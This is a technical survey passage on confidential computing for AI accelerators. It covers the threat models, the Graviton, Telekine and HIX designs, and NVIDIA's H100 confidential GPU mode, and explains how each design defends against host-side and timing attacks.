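# Trusted execution on AI accelerators: trusting a CPU enclave or the accelerator alone

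## What trusted execution is and how a host controls an accelerator

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated place to run code. It can prove to a remote party what code it is running, which is called attestation. A TEE lets people compute on someone else's machine, typically a cloud provider's, without revealing their data to the machine's owner. Encryption protects data on disks and networks, but a processor normally needs data unencrypted while working on it, and anyone who administers the machine can read the data at that moment. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023), published by an industry body called the Confidential Computing Consortium, defines confidential computing as the protection of this "data in use" inside a hardware-based, attested TEE. The consortium's *Common Terminology for Confidential Computing* (2022) lists three attributes of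 a TEE: data confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), data integrity (they cannot change the data undetected) and code integrity (they cannot change the program).

Researchers use the term more loosely. Schneider, Masti and colleagues (2022) found no single accepted definition in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", the security field's label for a survey). They instead compared CPU designs by four properties: a launch that outsiders can verify, isolation at run time, secure storage, and trusted input and output. An accelerator falls under input and output because it is a peripheral to the CPU.

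The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware and software whose failure could break the security guarantee. Designers try to keep it small because each added component could contain a bug that breaks the guarantee.

Server processors offer two kinds of TEE. A CPU enclave, such as Intel SGX, protects one application from the operating system and from the hypervisor, the software that divides a machine among several virtual machines. SGX keeps the enclave's code and data in a reserved part of main memory. The processor encrypts this memory and blocks all other software from accessing it. The untrusted operating system still manages virtual memory, but the hardware checks its address mappings against a protected record. A confidential virtual machine, such as one built with Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, protects a whole guest operating system from the hypervisor. The TCB then includes the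 guest operating system, so much more code must be trusted than with a single application. Some authors call both kinds enclaves, but reserving "CPU enclave" for SGX and similar designs avoids confusion.

A remote user also needs evidence that the TEE is real. That evidence starts with the root of trust, the component that holds a device's unique secret. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which the secret is stored in fuses that nobody can rewrite. At each boot, the root of trust derives an identity key from the secret. The manufacturer certifies the public half of that key, and the identity key endorses further keys that sign attestation reports. A report contains measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of the firmware and of the code first loaded into the TEE. The firmware hashes come from measured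 boot, in which each stage of start-up records a hash of the next stage before running it.

Remote attestation is the exchange of such a report. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the internet standards body IETF, names the roles. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party acts on the verdict, for example by releasing the key that decrypts its data. A valid report identifies the program, but someone still has to examine the code to determine whether it leaks its input.

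### One matrix multiplication, from application to GPU and back

An accelerator has its own processing units and, in a server, usually its own memory, but the host has to give it work. The host is the server's CPU, main memory, operating system, hypervisor and drivers. The host and accelerator communicate over a bus, normally PCI Express (PCIe). With memory-mapped input and output (MMIO), the device's registers and memory appear in the host's address space, and software reads or writes them like ordinary memory. With direct memory access (DMA), the device itself copies data in bulk to or from main memory. *Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) explains that an MMIO access depends on routing registers and address maps to reach the right device, and that privileged software on the host can change these.

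*Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) uses the example of an application that multiplies two matrices, A and B, on an NVIDIA GPU and reads back the product, C. Two layers of host software sit between the application and the GPU. The runtime, here NVIDIA's CUDA library, turns the application's calls into GPU commands. The driver, which runs with operating-system privileges, allocates the GPU's memory and submits the work. An attacker who controls the host can attack the computation at every step.

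1. The application's first CUDA call creates a context, meaning the memory and state that belong to one job on the GPU. The runtime reserves a DMA buffer in main memory for transfers. The driver sets up a channel, the queue through which the context submits commands, and writes the channel's page tables into GPU memory over MMIO. Page tables translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations. The runtime then copies over the kernel, which in GPU programming is the piece of code that the chip will execute. An attacker can substitute another kernel at this point, or route the whole session to an emulated device.

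2. The application asks for GPU memory to hold A, B and C. The driver picks the physical pages and updates the page tables. A compromised driver can map the same pages into a second channel as well, from which the attacker's own kernel can read them.

3. The application fills A and B in main memory and asks for a copy. Both matrices pass through the DMA buffer in the clear, where the operating system can read or alter them.

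4. To order the copy, the runtime writes a group of commands into a command buffer, records the group's size and position in a ring buffer, and updates a register over MMIO. The GPU's command processor, the unit that receives commands and passes them on, fetches the group and hands it to the copy engine. That engine translates the source and destination addresses and starts the DMA transfer. By altering the command, the attacker redirects the copy. Dropping, repeating or reordering commands does damage too.

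5. The launch of the multiplication travels by the same route. Its commands carry the address of the kernel's code, the entry point, the arrangement of threads, and parameters such as the pointers to the matrices and their dimensions. An attacker who edits any of these can run different code, or have the right code multiply the wrong numbers.

6. The application copies C back to main memory, again in the clear, and frees the GPU memory. If nothing erases the freed pages, the next job that receives them can read what is left.

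An attacker can also skip all six steps and read GPU memory directly through its MMIO window, or attach a probe to the PCIe bus.

Volos and colleagues point out that moving the application into a CPU enclave does not solve this, because the matrices leave the enclave on their way to the GPU. Encrypting them in transit protects them in the DMA buffer and on the bus, but the GPU must decrypt them to multiply them, and from then on their safety depends on who controls the page tables and the commands. In *ASCEND-CC*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024) work through the same multiplication on a Huawei Ascend NPU (neural processing unit, a chip specialized for AI) and find subtler attacks. The host tells the chip where the output will be, so a hostile host can give the location of the decrypted input or the model, and an ordinary "copy the result" command then exports that instead. It can also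 insert a task that copies some of the model's parameters into the results meant for the person who supplied the data, which leaks those parameters even though the host reads nothing it should not.

Protection therefore needs authenticated encryption on the path, which hides the data and reveals tampering. It also needs secure resource management, which means allocating memory, queues and compute units so that no untrusted party can reach another's data through the allocation. Designs differ mainly in where they manage resources. A driver running inside trusted CPU software can do it, or the accelerator can, as in Graviton, where the GPU's command processor checks who owns each page. How much there is to check depends on the chip. On a GPU, the runtime and driver direct execution throughout. For Graphcore's Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU), another AI chip, the compiler fixes the allocation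 and scheduling of every core and memory region in advance, so the host has far fewer decisions to corrupt.

### The usual attacker

Most of this literature assumes a strong attacker. In the threat models of Graviton and of Graphcore's trusted-execution extension, ITX, the attacker controls all host software, including the operating system, hypervisor and drivers. The attacker also has physical access to the server, and so can snoop on main memory and tamper with traffic on the PCIe bus, but is assumed unable to get inside the chip packages. Graviton extends trust to on-package memory, which sits in the same package as the GPU and connects to it through silicon that is very hard to tap.

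Designs differ in which attacks they try to stop. Jang and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the PCIe bus and on GPU memory because they aim to protect unmodified GPUs, which have no defense against such attacks. Schneider and colleagues found no CPU design that defended against an invasive attacker who strips a chip layer by layer or manipulates its clock and voltage to cause faults.

Nearly all threat models exclude two kinds of attack. The first is denial of service. Whoever owns the server can always switch it off, so designers promise that an attacker cannot read or falsify the work, but not that the work will finish. The second is side channels, meaning leaks through timing, power consumption or patterns of memory access. Graviton and Ascend-CC exclude them altogether, while ITX excludes most of them but aims to stop leaks through memory access patterns. Designers exclude side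 channels more for convenience than because they judge the danger to be small. In *Telekine*, Hunt, Jia and colleagues criticized proposals for GPU TEEs for ignoring "very real side-channel concerns" and demonstrated a new attack. A proof that a design is secure under the usual threat model therefore does not show that it resists side-channel attacks.

### Three parties, and what it means to remove the CPU

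The classic cloud TEE involves two parties, a user and a provider whom the user does not trust. AI work commonly involves three. The cloud provider owns the servers and runs their software. The model owner has paid for expensive training and wants to keep the model's parameters secret. The data owner wants to use the model on data such as medical records or business documents. Dhar and colleagues assume that none of the three trusts the others, though they note that the cloud provider may also be the model owner. Under this assumption, the system must protect the prompts from the model owner and the parameters from the data owner, as well as protecting both from the cloud provider. In both Ascend-CC and ITX, each party checks the accelerator's attestation and then agrees on its own key with the accelerator.

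An accelerator-only design trusts the accelerator and none of the host's hardware or software. "Removing the CPU" means only that the CPU is no longer trusted, and the host still takes part in running the job. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) describes ITX, in which an untrusted runtime on the host requests the creation of the TEE, relays attestation reports and key-exchange messages, and supplies the encrypted code and data. The runtime can also end the job at any time, so ITX does not guarantee availability or progress.

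Users must also trust their own computers. With ITX, the model developer compiles and encrypts the job in a "clean room", a trusted environment away from the cloud, and the data owners prepare and encrypt their data in their own clean rooms. The developer also relies on the machine-learning framework and the compiler to translate the model correctly. Parties that distrust one another can each review the source and compile it locally to check that they get the same binaries. For a chatbot, Dhar and colleagues imagine a browser extension that splits the user's text into tokens and encrypts them before they leave the machine, but malware on that machine would still see the prompt.

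An accelerator-only design can still include CPUs. The Ascend 910A has four general-purpose Arm-type cores for AI tasks, which Ascend-CC also uses for encryption. Another core of the same family boots a minimal Linux kernel and manages the PCIe interface. The TCB of Ascend-CC therefore contains both a CPU and an operating system. The chip differs from a server CPU in who controls it. It accepts only firmware that its manufacturer has signed, and the cloud provider cannot replace that firmware. Every design still requires trust in the manufacturer and its system for issuing certificates.

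Vaswani and colleagues also list what a user would add to the TCB by pairing the IPU with a CPU TEE. SGX would add the CPU package and any software the enclave hosts, which may include the training script, framework, compiler and runtime. A confidential virtual machine may also add the kernel driver and a guest operating system. The choice between the approaches depends largely on whether the extra software is useful enough to justify trusting it.

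### How common each approach is

*SoK*, a survey by Wang, Huang and colleagues for the 2026 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), sorts 51 accelerator TEE designs into three classes. Host-type designs put the control logic in privileged CPU-side software or firmware. Accelerator-type designs put it in the accelerator or in extra hardware on the bus. Mixed designs divide it between the two sides, as do Intel's TDX Connect and AMD's SEV-TIO, which let a confidential virtual machine extend its protection to a device. The survey's tables list 16 host-type designs, 31 accelerator-type and 4 mixed.

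Of the 51 designs, 42 rely on a CPU TEE, including 22 of the 31 classed as accelerator-type. The class names describe where designers placed the control logic, so they don't show everything the user has to trust. For example, the accelerator-type designs include Graviton, which keeps the application and runtime in an enclave, and NVIDIA's H100, which works with a confidential virtual machine.

The other nine do not, and Wang and colleagues conclude that a CPU TEE is not strictly necessary, mainly because a driver can manage memory without seeing its contents. A design can therefore encrypt the sensitive contents and leave the driver outside the TCB. The argument is sound provided that something trustworthy checks the driver's allocations. But fewer than nine of the designs may be complete alternatives. For five of them (GuardNN, Plutus, Salus-GPU, Securator and SeDA), the survey lists a memory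 encryption engine but no attestation module, and without attestation a remote user cannot tell a genuine device from an imitation. In 2024, Dhar and colleagues knew of only two earlier systems that required no trust in the host, ITX and ShEF. ShEF is a design for FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure.

The designs also differ in what the user must trust. Some rely on a trusted CPU alongside the accelerator and run the application, and often the driver, inside a CPU enclave or confidential virtual machine. Others trust only the accelerator and treat the host as a carrier of encrypted traffic. A third group puts a separate security controller on the bus between host and accelerator, which can protect chips that have no security features of their own. HETEE, an early design of this kind, does not need a CPU TEE, but the more recent ccAI does.

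## Graviton: a CPU enclave with memory ownership checked by the GPU

Graviton, the earliest of the 51 designs in the survey by Wang and colleagues, divides trust between two chips. A CPU enclave runs the application and the GPU runtime and holds the keys, while the GPU isolates jobs from one another. The driver, operating system and hypervisor are outside the TCB, although the driver still allocates the GPU's memory.

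One reason for this split is the size of the driver. Wang and colleagues count 1.4 million lines of code in NVIDIA's open-source kernel driver, and a design that trusts the driver has to trust all of it. A driver can manage memory without seeing its contents, so Graviton only has to check the driver's choices, which is much simpler than making them. The GPU is the natural place to check them because every mapping takes effect there. The application still needs a general-purpose processor, and the enclave gives it one next to the GPU. Developers keep the CUDA programming model and link their programs against Graviton's version of the runtime.

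The split also requires few changes to the GPU. Graviton checks page tables only when they change, and its hardware changes are confined to the command processor and the PCIe interface. The GPU's cores, memory controller and memory management unit (which translates addresses) stay as they are. Volos and colleagues rejected SGX-style checks on every address translation because GPUs lose a lot of performance when translation slows down. They also rejected dividing the GPU's memory permanently among jobs, which would leave much of it idle, and encrypting it, which would use up capacity and bandwidth. Leaving the memory unencrypted is safe only if on-package memory can be trusted.

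The trusted part of the host is small only compared with a full software stack. It includes the application, the CPU package with its SGX implementation, and the runtime. NVIDIA's runtime is closed-source, and Wang and colleagues report that gdev, an open-source substitute, has 0.3 million lines of code.

### Contexts, channels and keys

A protected job runs in a secure context, which is a GPU context tied to one cryptographic key pair. The runtime in the enclave keeps the private key. Each secure context submits its commands through one or more secure channels.

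To open a channel, the driver sends the command processor a CH_CREATE command that contains the runtime's public key. The command processor generates a new symmetric key for the context's channels and encrypts it with the public key. It puts the encrypted key into a report, together with a hash of the public key, the firmware version and flags that show whether debugging is on. The GPU signs the report with an attestation key endorsed by a secret built into the chip. The driver returns the report to the runtime, which checks the signature and the hash and decrypts the channel key. The driver relays every message but cannot read the key, and if it substituted its own public key, the hash would not match.

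From then on, the runtime encrypts every command with AES-GCM. A counter for each channel supplies the initialization vector, which must be different for each message. The GPU keeps the same count, so authentication fails if the host drops, repeats or reorders a command.

Wang and colleagues criticize Graviton for protecting individual commands but not their sequence, which they argue would let a malicious host reorder the layers of an AI model. The counter seems to prevent this within one channel, since the GPU accepts commands only in the order in which the runtime encrypted them. The criticism is stronger where a model owner and a data owner distrust each other, because a Graviton context has a single key pair and whoever controls the runtime can submit any task to it.

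### Memory regions and the ownership table

Graviton divides the GPU's memory into three regions. Host software can read and write the unprotected region over MMIO, and the driver uses it for non-sensitive items such as synchronization buffers. The protected region holds the jobs' code and data, along with the page tables. The driver decides what goes where in this region but cannot read or write it. Only the command processor can access the hidden region, where it stores channel keys and the record of who owns each page. Untrusted host software sets the region sizes at start-up, so an attacker could prevent jobs from running by making the protected region tiny, but could not read their data.

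Volos and colleagues state four invariants, which together amount to isolation. For any sensitive page P that belongs to a secure context:

1. No channel of another context can map P.
2. Nobody can unmap P without authorization from the holder of the channel key.
3. Untrusted host software cannot reach P over MMIO.
4. P no longer holds its old contents when another context maps it.

Simple range checks in the PCIe controller enforce the ban on MMIO access. The command processor enforces the mapping rules using a table called the Protected Memory Metadata, which has one entry for each physical page. Each entry records which channel owns the page, whether the page is free or mapped, how many channels map it, and whether it is locked. A locked page belongs to a secure channel, and unmapping it requires the runtime's authorization. Two other fields help the command processor find the page's virtual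 address and tell whether a page table is empty.

The table takes up about 0.2% of the GPU's memory, whatever the memory size, because it has one 8-byte entry for each 4,096-byte page. That is 12 MB for a GPU with 6 GB of memory and 160 MB for one with 80 GB.

The driver can no longer write page tables directly. It must send requests to the command processor using five new commands. GPU page tables have two levels. A page directory points to page tables, whose entries point to physical pages.

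| Command | Effect | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| CH_CREATE | Creates a channel and sets its page directory | The directory and the channel's descriptor must be on free pages in the protected region |
| CH_PDE | Adds a page table to the directory or removes one | A new table needs free protected pages, or pages that the same context already owns; a locked table must be empty before removal |
| CH_PTE | Maps virtual addresses to physical pages or removes mappings | New pages must be free or already belong to the same context; unmapping locked pages requires the runtime's authorization |
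| CH_MEASURE | Returns a digest of the contents of a range of addresses | The runtime verifies the result with the channel key |
| CH_DESTROY | Closes a channel and frees its memory | Without the runtime's authorization, the command processor wipes the pages that only this channel uses |

Each authorization is a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that only a holder of the channel key can compute. For CH_PTE, the MAC covers the channel's number, the starting address and the size of the range. It also uses the channel's counter, so the driver cannot reuse an old MAC.

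The driver doesn't have the channel key, so Graviton lets it send these commands through bootstrap channels, which it can set up over MMIO in unprotected memory. A bootstrap channel can configure other channels, but it cannot send commands to the copy or compute engines, which could read protected data. It also cannot configure another bootstrap channel. Otherwise, an attacker could present a victim's pages as a bootstrap channel's page tables and then overwrite those pages with seemingly routine updates.

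### A malicious driver tries to map a victim's page

Suppose a victim's application has stored part of a matrix in physical page 5,000, which belongs to channel 7. An attacker who controls the driver wants to read the page. On an ordinary GPU, the driver could also map the page into a second channel, an attack called page aliasing.

On a Graviton GPU, the attacker can still create a channel, say channel 9, with its own key pair. The driver then sends a CH_PTE command to map an address in channel 9 to page 5,000. The command processor looks up the page in the ownership table, which lists it as mapped and owned by channel 7. A context may share a page among its own channels, so the command processor compares the hashes of the public keys behind channels 7 and 9. The hashes differ, so the command fails and the page tables don't change.

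The attacker has other options, and a different check stops each of them:

- The driver can ask to unmap page 5,000 from channel 7 first, so that the page becomes free. The page is locked, so the command needs a MAC that the driver cannot compute.
- It can create channel 9 with the victim's public key, which is no secret. The new channel then belongs to the victim's context and may share its pages. But the command processor encrypts the channel key so that only the victim's runtime can decrypt it, and the attacker has no way to submit work to the channel.
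- It can try to edit the page tables over MMIO, but they are in the protected region.
- It can destroy channel 7 without authorization. Graviton allows this so that the driver can recover memory after an application crashes. The command processor clears the pages before releasing them, so the victim loses its work but not its secrets.

A malicious driver could also place the victim's matrix in unprotected memory from the start, where the host can read it. Graviton permits such mappings because some buffers need them. To let the runtime detect this attack, CH_PTE returns a summary of what it has mapped, including how many pages are in the protected region, with a MAC under the channel key. The runtime checks the summary before putting anything sensitive in the new memory.

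These checks make it harder to compact memory. Drivers normally move data to close gaps between allocations, but Graviton's driver cannot access protected data, so free memory can become fragmented. Volos and colleagues left hardware support for compaction to future work.

### Copying data and launching a kernel

Graviton's ownership checks protect data once it is inside the GPU. To copy data there securely, the runtime must first install a GPU kernel that checks and decrypts the data.

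1. The runtime allocates protected memory and copies the decryption kernel into it unencrypted. The kernel is not secret, but an attacker could alter it on the way. The runtime therefore uses CH_MEASURE to obtain a digest of the kernel as it stands in GPU memory, and compares this with a digest computed in the enclave.
2. To copy a matrix, the runtime encrypts it in the enclave with a fresh key and places the result in ordinary main memory.
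3. It sends an encrypted command that tells the GPU to fetch the data by DMA.
4. It sends another encrypted command, which launches the decryption kernel. The command's parameters include the address of the data, the decryption key and the expected authentication tag.
5. The kernel computes the tag from the encrypted data. If the tag matches, the kernel decrypts the matrix in place.

Because this encryption runs in software, the runtime can change the algorithm without new hardware. To launch an application's own kernel, the runtime transfers the code and constants using the same secure copy, then sends the launch command over the encrypted channel. The host can no longer change the code, its entry point or its parameters. When the application frees memory, the runtime runs a kernel that overwrites the pages before giving the driver the MAC it needs to unmap them.

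### An evaluation on emulated hardware

Volos and colleagues could not change the command processor of a real GPU, so they emulated the new commands. Their software translated each new command into a series of existing commands that triggered interrupts on the host. Code in the driver caught the interrupts, reassembled the command, and carried out the checks and page-table updates over PCIe. The test machine had an Intel Xeon processor and an NVIDIA GTX Titan Black GPU with 6 GB of memory, and it ran open-source versions of the CUDA runtime and the driver.

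Graviton's protection added 17% to the time needed to train an image classifier on Cifar-10, a dataset of tiny color pictures. It added 33% for a network trained on handwritten digits and 26% for BlackScholes, an option-pricing program. The classifier launches many short kernels, and the GPU must decrypt commands for each launch. Training took 53% longer when the emulator decrypted these commands in software. The 17% is an estimate for a GPU with an encryption engine in its command processor. The researchers obtained it by sending the commands unencrypted and adding a delay based on the published speed of such an engine.

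Copying 64 MB took 177 milliseconds instead of 11, and the GPU's ordinary cores spent half of that time on AES decryption. Dedicated AES hardware would save much of the decryption time, and NVIDIA's H100, which appeared years later, has it in its copy engines.

The emulation probably overstates the overhead of the new commands, because each lookup in the ownership table had to cross the PCIe bus. But the prototype did not run the application and runtime inside SGX, so the 17–33% range excludes the enclave's overhead. The range also comes from small workloads of 2018, so it is a poor guide to the overhead for large language models.

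No manufacturer has adopted the whole design. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of the H100, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) note that researchers could evaluate Graviton only by emulation because NVIDIA's GPUs are proprietary. Like Graviton, the H100 has a region of memory that the host cannot reach, and it verifies signed commands for erasing memory. But NVIDIA put the driver inside a confidential virtual machine and trusts it, so the H100 does not test Graviton's main claim that the GPU can constrain an untrusted driver.

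### Telekine: timing leaks and a runtime on the user's machine

The side channels that Graviton does not cover are a particular problem for GPUs because an application sends work to the GPU in many small pieces, and the host can time each one. Encryption hides a command's contents but not when the GPU finishes executing it.

In 2020, Hunt and colleagues demonstrated an attack that exploits this leak in ResNet50, a widely used image-recognition network. Each layer of such a network corresponds roughly to one GPU kernel. The researchers recorded how long each kernel ran while the network processed pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and then trained a second model to guess a picture's class from those times alone. An attacker could do the same with their own pictures, without any of the victim's data.

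The second model was right 78% of the time when choosing between two classes, where guessing would give 50%. With three classes it was right 55% of the time, and with four, 42%. With 30 classes it was right only about 6% of the time, which is still about 1.9 times the rate for guessing. Larger batches made the attack stronger. With 32 pictures from one of four classes, accuracy rose to 65%. The network's total running time revealed almost nothing. Hunt and colleagues suspect that multiplying by zero takes a different amount of time from other multiplications, which would make the times depend on which features a picture contains.

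The attack recovers a picture's likely class from a short list of candidates, not the picture itself. That could still matter for a medical scan with two possible diagnoses. The results come from AMD GPUs, and the attack was much weaker on NVIDIA GPUs in preliminary tests.

Current hardware still has this kind of leak. On the H100, Gu and colleagues found that the host can see unencrypted details of the message queues between the driver and the GPU, as well as some signals that mark a task as complete. They also measured 4,394 memory transfers and found that 4,096-byte transfers took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so timing reveals something about size. They did not try to infer users' data from these signals. The part of NVIDIA's software that launches kernels is closed-source, and they could not determine how well it protects the launches.

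#### Traffic that does not depend on the data

Hunt and colleagues built Telekine in response. It makes communication with the GPU data-oblivious, meaning that nothing the host can observe depends on the secret data. Telekine reduces all of an application's requests to kernel launches and memory copies, pads or splits requests of each kind to a fixed size, and sends them on a fixed schedule. When the application has nothing to send, Telekine sends dummy launches and copies.

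A fixed schedule alone would not hide when a kernel finishes. A GPU normally carries out an application's requests in order, so a copy of the result waits for the kernel that computes it, and the host can tell from the start of the copy when the kernel finished. Telekine therefore uses separate GPU queues for launches and copies. For an application that copies in a picture, runs a kernel on it and copies out the answer, Telekine puts three kernels in the launch queue. The first waits inside the GPU until a buffer with the right tag arrives, the second is the application's kernel, and the third writes the answer to another buffer and tags it. Meanwhile, the copy queue keeps moving fixed-size blocks in both directions. Telekine repeatedly fetches the output buffer and discards what it gets until the tag shows that the answer is there.

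The schedule for machine learning was 512 launches every 15 milliseconds and 1 MB of data copied in each direction every 30 milliseconds. The copies alone use 533 megabits per second for as long as the application runs.

Telekine assumes a GPU TEE much like Graviton's, with some additions. The GPU must hide the interrupts that signal when a kernel finishes, accept dummy launches, and take commands from its queue at a steady rate however long each kernel runs. It must also keep other users' jobs from leaking information through shared hardware, most simply by running one user's work at a time. No such GPU existed, so the prototype used software on the server to simulate the overhead of decrypting launch commands.

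#### Moving the runtime off the server

Fixing the traffic does not protect an application that runs on the server. SGX and Arm's TrustZone are not designed to stop side channels, and rewriting a large application so its behavior never depends on its data is hard and often makes it much slower. Hunt and colleagues avoided the problem by moving the application and the GPU runtime to the user's own computer, which needs no GPU. A library there intercepts the application's GPU calls, encrypts them and sends them over the internet. A program on the server, called the relay, passes them to the GPU. The relay is untrusted, and Telekine treats it as part of the network.

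Telekine takes the server's CPU out of the TCB entirely. This works because a GPU like Graviton's checks only whether a command comes from someone who holds the right key, not where that person's software runs. Volos and colleagues had already allowed for a trusted application on an "on-premise machine" in place of an enclave, and they named removing the dependence on CPU TEEs as future work. The survey by Wang and colleagues lists SGX among Telekine's trusted components and counts Telekine among the 42 designs that rely on a CPU TEE. That doesn't match the system Hunt and colleagues describe, so the count appears to be at least one too high.

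Telekine slows programs down because the user's computer and the GPU communicate over a network. Hunt and colleagues ran it over a simulated connection with a 10-millisecond round trip and compared it with an unprotected machine with a locally attached GPU. Training three image-recognition networks took 10% to 22% longer with Telekine. With a 50-millisecond round trip, the slowest of the three took about twice as long as on the unprotected machine. Graph algorithms took 18% to 29% longer on one GPU and about 40% longer on two, because data passing between the GPUs had to travel through the user's computer.

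Telekine slowed short tasks the most. Classifying one picture with ResNet50 took 273 milliseconds instead of 20, while a batch of 64 took 389 instead of 233. Over a real connection between Austin and Dallas, the batch of 64 took only 4% longer than on an unprotected server at the same distance. Telekine is therefore much better suited to training and large batches than to a service that has to answer one request at a time.

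The host can still tell machine learning from graph processing, because different kinds of application use different schedules. It can also see how long the whole job lasts unless the user disguises that. Jobs in the two GPU queues might slow each other down in ways the host could measure, although Hunt and colleagues saw no sign of this in their tests.

Telekine works well for a user who owns both the model and the data, since that user has to trust their own computer anyway. But a company that sells access to a secret model could not use it in this form, because the application that loads the model would run on the customer's machine.

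## Keeping the device driver in trusted CPU software: HIX and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs

Graviton leaves the driver untrusted and adds hardware to the GPU that checks the driver's decisions. The alternative is to trust the driver and protect it from the rest of the host. HIX, a 2019 research design, runs the driver in a CPU enclave, while NVIDIA's commercial GPUs rely on a driver inside a confidential virtual machine.

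The main argument for trusting the driver is compatibility. The application, runtime and driver are all on the trusted side, so they can work together as they do on an ordinary machine. In the NVIDIA white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) call this a "lift and shift" approach, in which customers' existing code should run without changes.

The accelerator also needs little or no new hardware. HIX doesn't change the GPU, so Jang and colleagues expect the method to work for other accelerators on the PCIe bus. NVIDIA added hardware, mainly to encrypt transfers and block the host, but left memory allocation to the driver.

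Unlike Graviton's driver, a trusted driver can also handle protected data. NVIDIA's driver, for example, can encrypt pages and move them between GPU memory and main memory as a program needs them.

Finally, if the application has to run on the server anyway, its user already trusts the server's CPU, so trusting the driver adds only software to the TCB. This argument is much weaker for a job that could run entirely on the accelerator, because the driver may then be the only reason to trust the CPU.

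### HIX: a driver in its own enclave

HIX (Heterogeneous Isolated eXecution) moves the essential parts of the driver into a dedicated SGX enclave, called the GPU enclave. Each application runs in its own enclave and sends its requests to the GPU enclave, the only software that can access the GPU. The operating system still handles minor tasks, such as assigning virtual addresses.

An ordinary SGX enclave protects the driver's own memory but not the MMIO through which the driver controls the GPU. The operating system could map the GPU's registers into its own address space or redirect the driver's commands. To prevent this, HIX changes the CPU's memory management unit and its PCIe root complex, which connects the CPU to the bus.

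The change to the memory management unit adds two instructions. EGCREATE records which enclave owns the GPU. EGADD records the virtual addresses that enclave uses to access the GPU and the matching physical addresses. The CPU keeps both records in memory that no software can read.

The operating system still writes the page tables. But before starting to use a translation that leads to the GPU, the CPU checks that the running program is the owning enclave and that the virtual and physical addresses match the record. If the operating system maps the GPU's registers for itself, the ownership check fails. If it points the driver's virtual address at ordinary memory, the physical address no longer matches.

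The change to the root complex protects the routing registers, which privileged software can normally rewrite. Once EGCREATE triggers a lockdown, the root complex discards any request to change the routing. HIX includes the routing settings in the GPU enclave's measurement, so a verifier can detect a route that an attacker altered before the lockdown.

HIX relies on the root complex to report only physical devices, which rules out a GPU emulated in software, instead of checking a signed certificate of identity from the GPU. The GPU enclave also measures the GPU's BIOS and resets the GPU to remove any code left on it.

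#### Sending data through two enclaves

Suppose an application wants to copy a matrix to the GPU.

1. The application's enclave and the GPU enclave attest to each other. Together with the GPU, they then agree on a shared key using Diffie-Hellman, a method of creating a shared secret over a channel that others can read.
2. The application's enclave sends an encrypted request, which includes the size of the matrix, through a message queue.
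3. It encrypts the matrix and puts the result in memory that both enclaves share. The operating system can read this memory but sees only encrypted data.
4. The GPU enclave tells the GPU to copy the encrypted matrix straight from the shared memory, and then launches a kernel on the GPU that decrypts it.

Because all three share one key, the GPU enclave doesn't have to decrypt the matrix and encrypt it again for the GPU.

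An attacker who controls the operating system can still kill the GPU enclave. The CPU keeps listing the dead enclave as the GPU's owner, so no other software can use the GPU until someone shuts the machine down and restarts it, which clears the GPU's memory.

#### The measured slowdown

Jang and colleagues emulated the new CPU features in a hypervisor and connected a real GPU, an NVIDIA GTX 580 with 1.5 GB of memory. They compared HIX with unprotected Gdev, the open-source GPU software they had built HIX on.

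On nine programs from Rodinia, a benchmark suite for parallel computing, HIX was 26.8% slower on average. The slowdown depended mostly on how much data a program moved for each unit of computation. Pathfinder, which copies 256 MB to the GPU, took about 2.5 times as long. Gaussian elimination, which copies 32 MB each way and computes for much longer, did not slow down.

The average understates HIX's slowdown on longer jobs. Three short programs ran faster under HIX because its prototype started tasks more quickly. The published times for the other six programs give an average slowdown of about 59%.

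A test with 11,264 by 11,264 matrices shows the same pattern. Adding two matrices took 4.9 seconds instead of 2.1, and multiplying them took 47.8 seconds instead of 44.9. Most of the overhead came from encryption, but a design with an untrusted driver also has to encrypt its transfers, so these results are not evidence against trusting the driver.

#### The limits of leaving the GPU unchanged

HIX sends GPU commands over the bus unencrypted. The lockdown stops software from redirecting them, but someone with special hardware on the bus could inject commands. HIX also does not support direct transfers between GPUs, and its prototype cannot move pages to and from main memory on demand.

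HIX also depends on SGX. Tom's Hardware reports in *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* that Intel plans to drop SGX from its server processors after the Diamond Rapids generation in favor of TDX.

Two later designs also avoid new accelerator hardware by relying on checked host software. Honeycomb analyzes each GPU program as it loads, before allowing it to run. ACAI, a design for Arm processors, uses trusted firmware and a small trusted monitor to control which memory an accelerator and a confidential virtual machine can share.

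### NVIDIA: a driver in a confidential virtual machine

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with its Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and kept it in the Blackwell generation. The application, CUDA and the driver all run inside a confidential virtual machine, on an Intel CPU with TDX or an AMD CPU with SEV. The hypervisor assigns whole GPUs to a single virtual machine.

Most of the GPU's memory becomes a protected region that the host cannot reach over PCIe. Gu and colleagues explain that once a compute engine on the GPU has accessed this region, any attempt by that engine to reach memory outside it causes a fault. A kernel therefore cannot write secrets directly to main memory. Data leaves through the GPU's copy engines, which encrypt it.

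#### Setting up the session

The driver and the GPU first establish shared keys using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard that lets hardware components authenticate each other and set up encrypted sessions. The driver contacts firmware on the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU, and the two agree on a master secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange.

On an H100, they derive 44 keys from this secret. Six protect messages and transfers between the driver and the GPU System Processor, and six protect work sent to a security processor called SEC2. The other 32 belong to eight copy engines, each with separate keys for application and driver use in each direction of transfer.

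A verifier in the virtual machine then checks the GPU's certificates and its signed report. CUDA programs can run only after this check succeeds and the user's software marks the GPU as ready.

#### Copying data through a bounce buffer

TDX and SEV-SNP normally prevent devices from reading a virtual machine's private memory, so the GPU cannot fetch data from there. The driver sets up bounce buffers, which are areas of shared memory that both the GPU and the host can access. To send a model's weights to the GPU:

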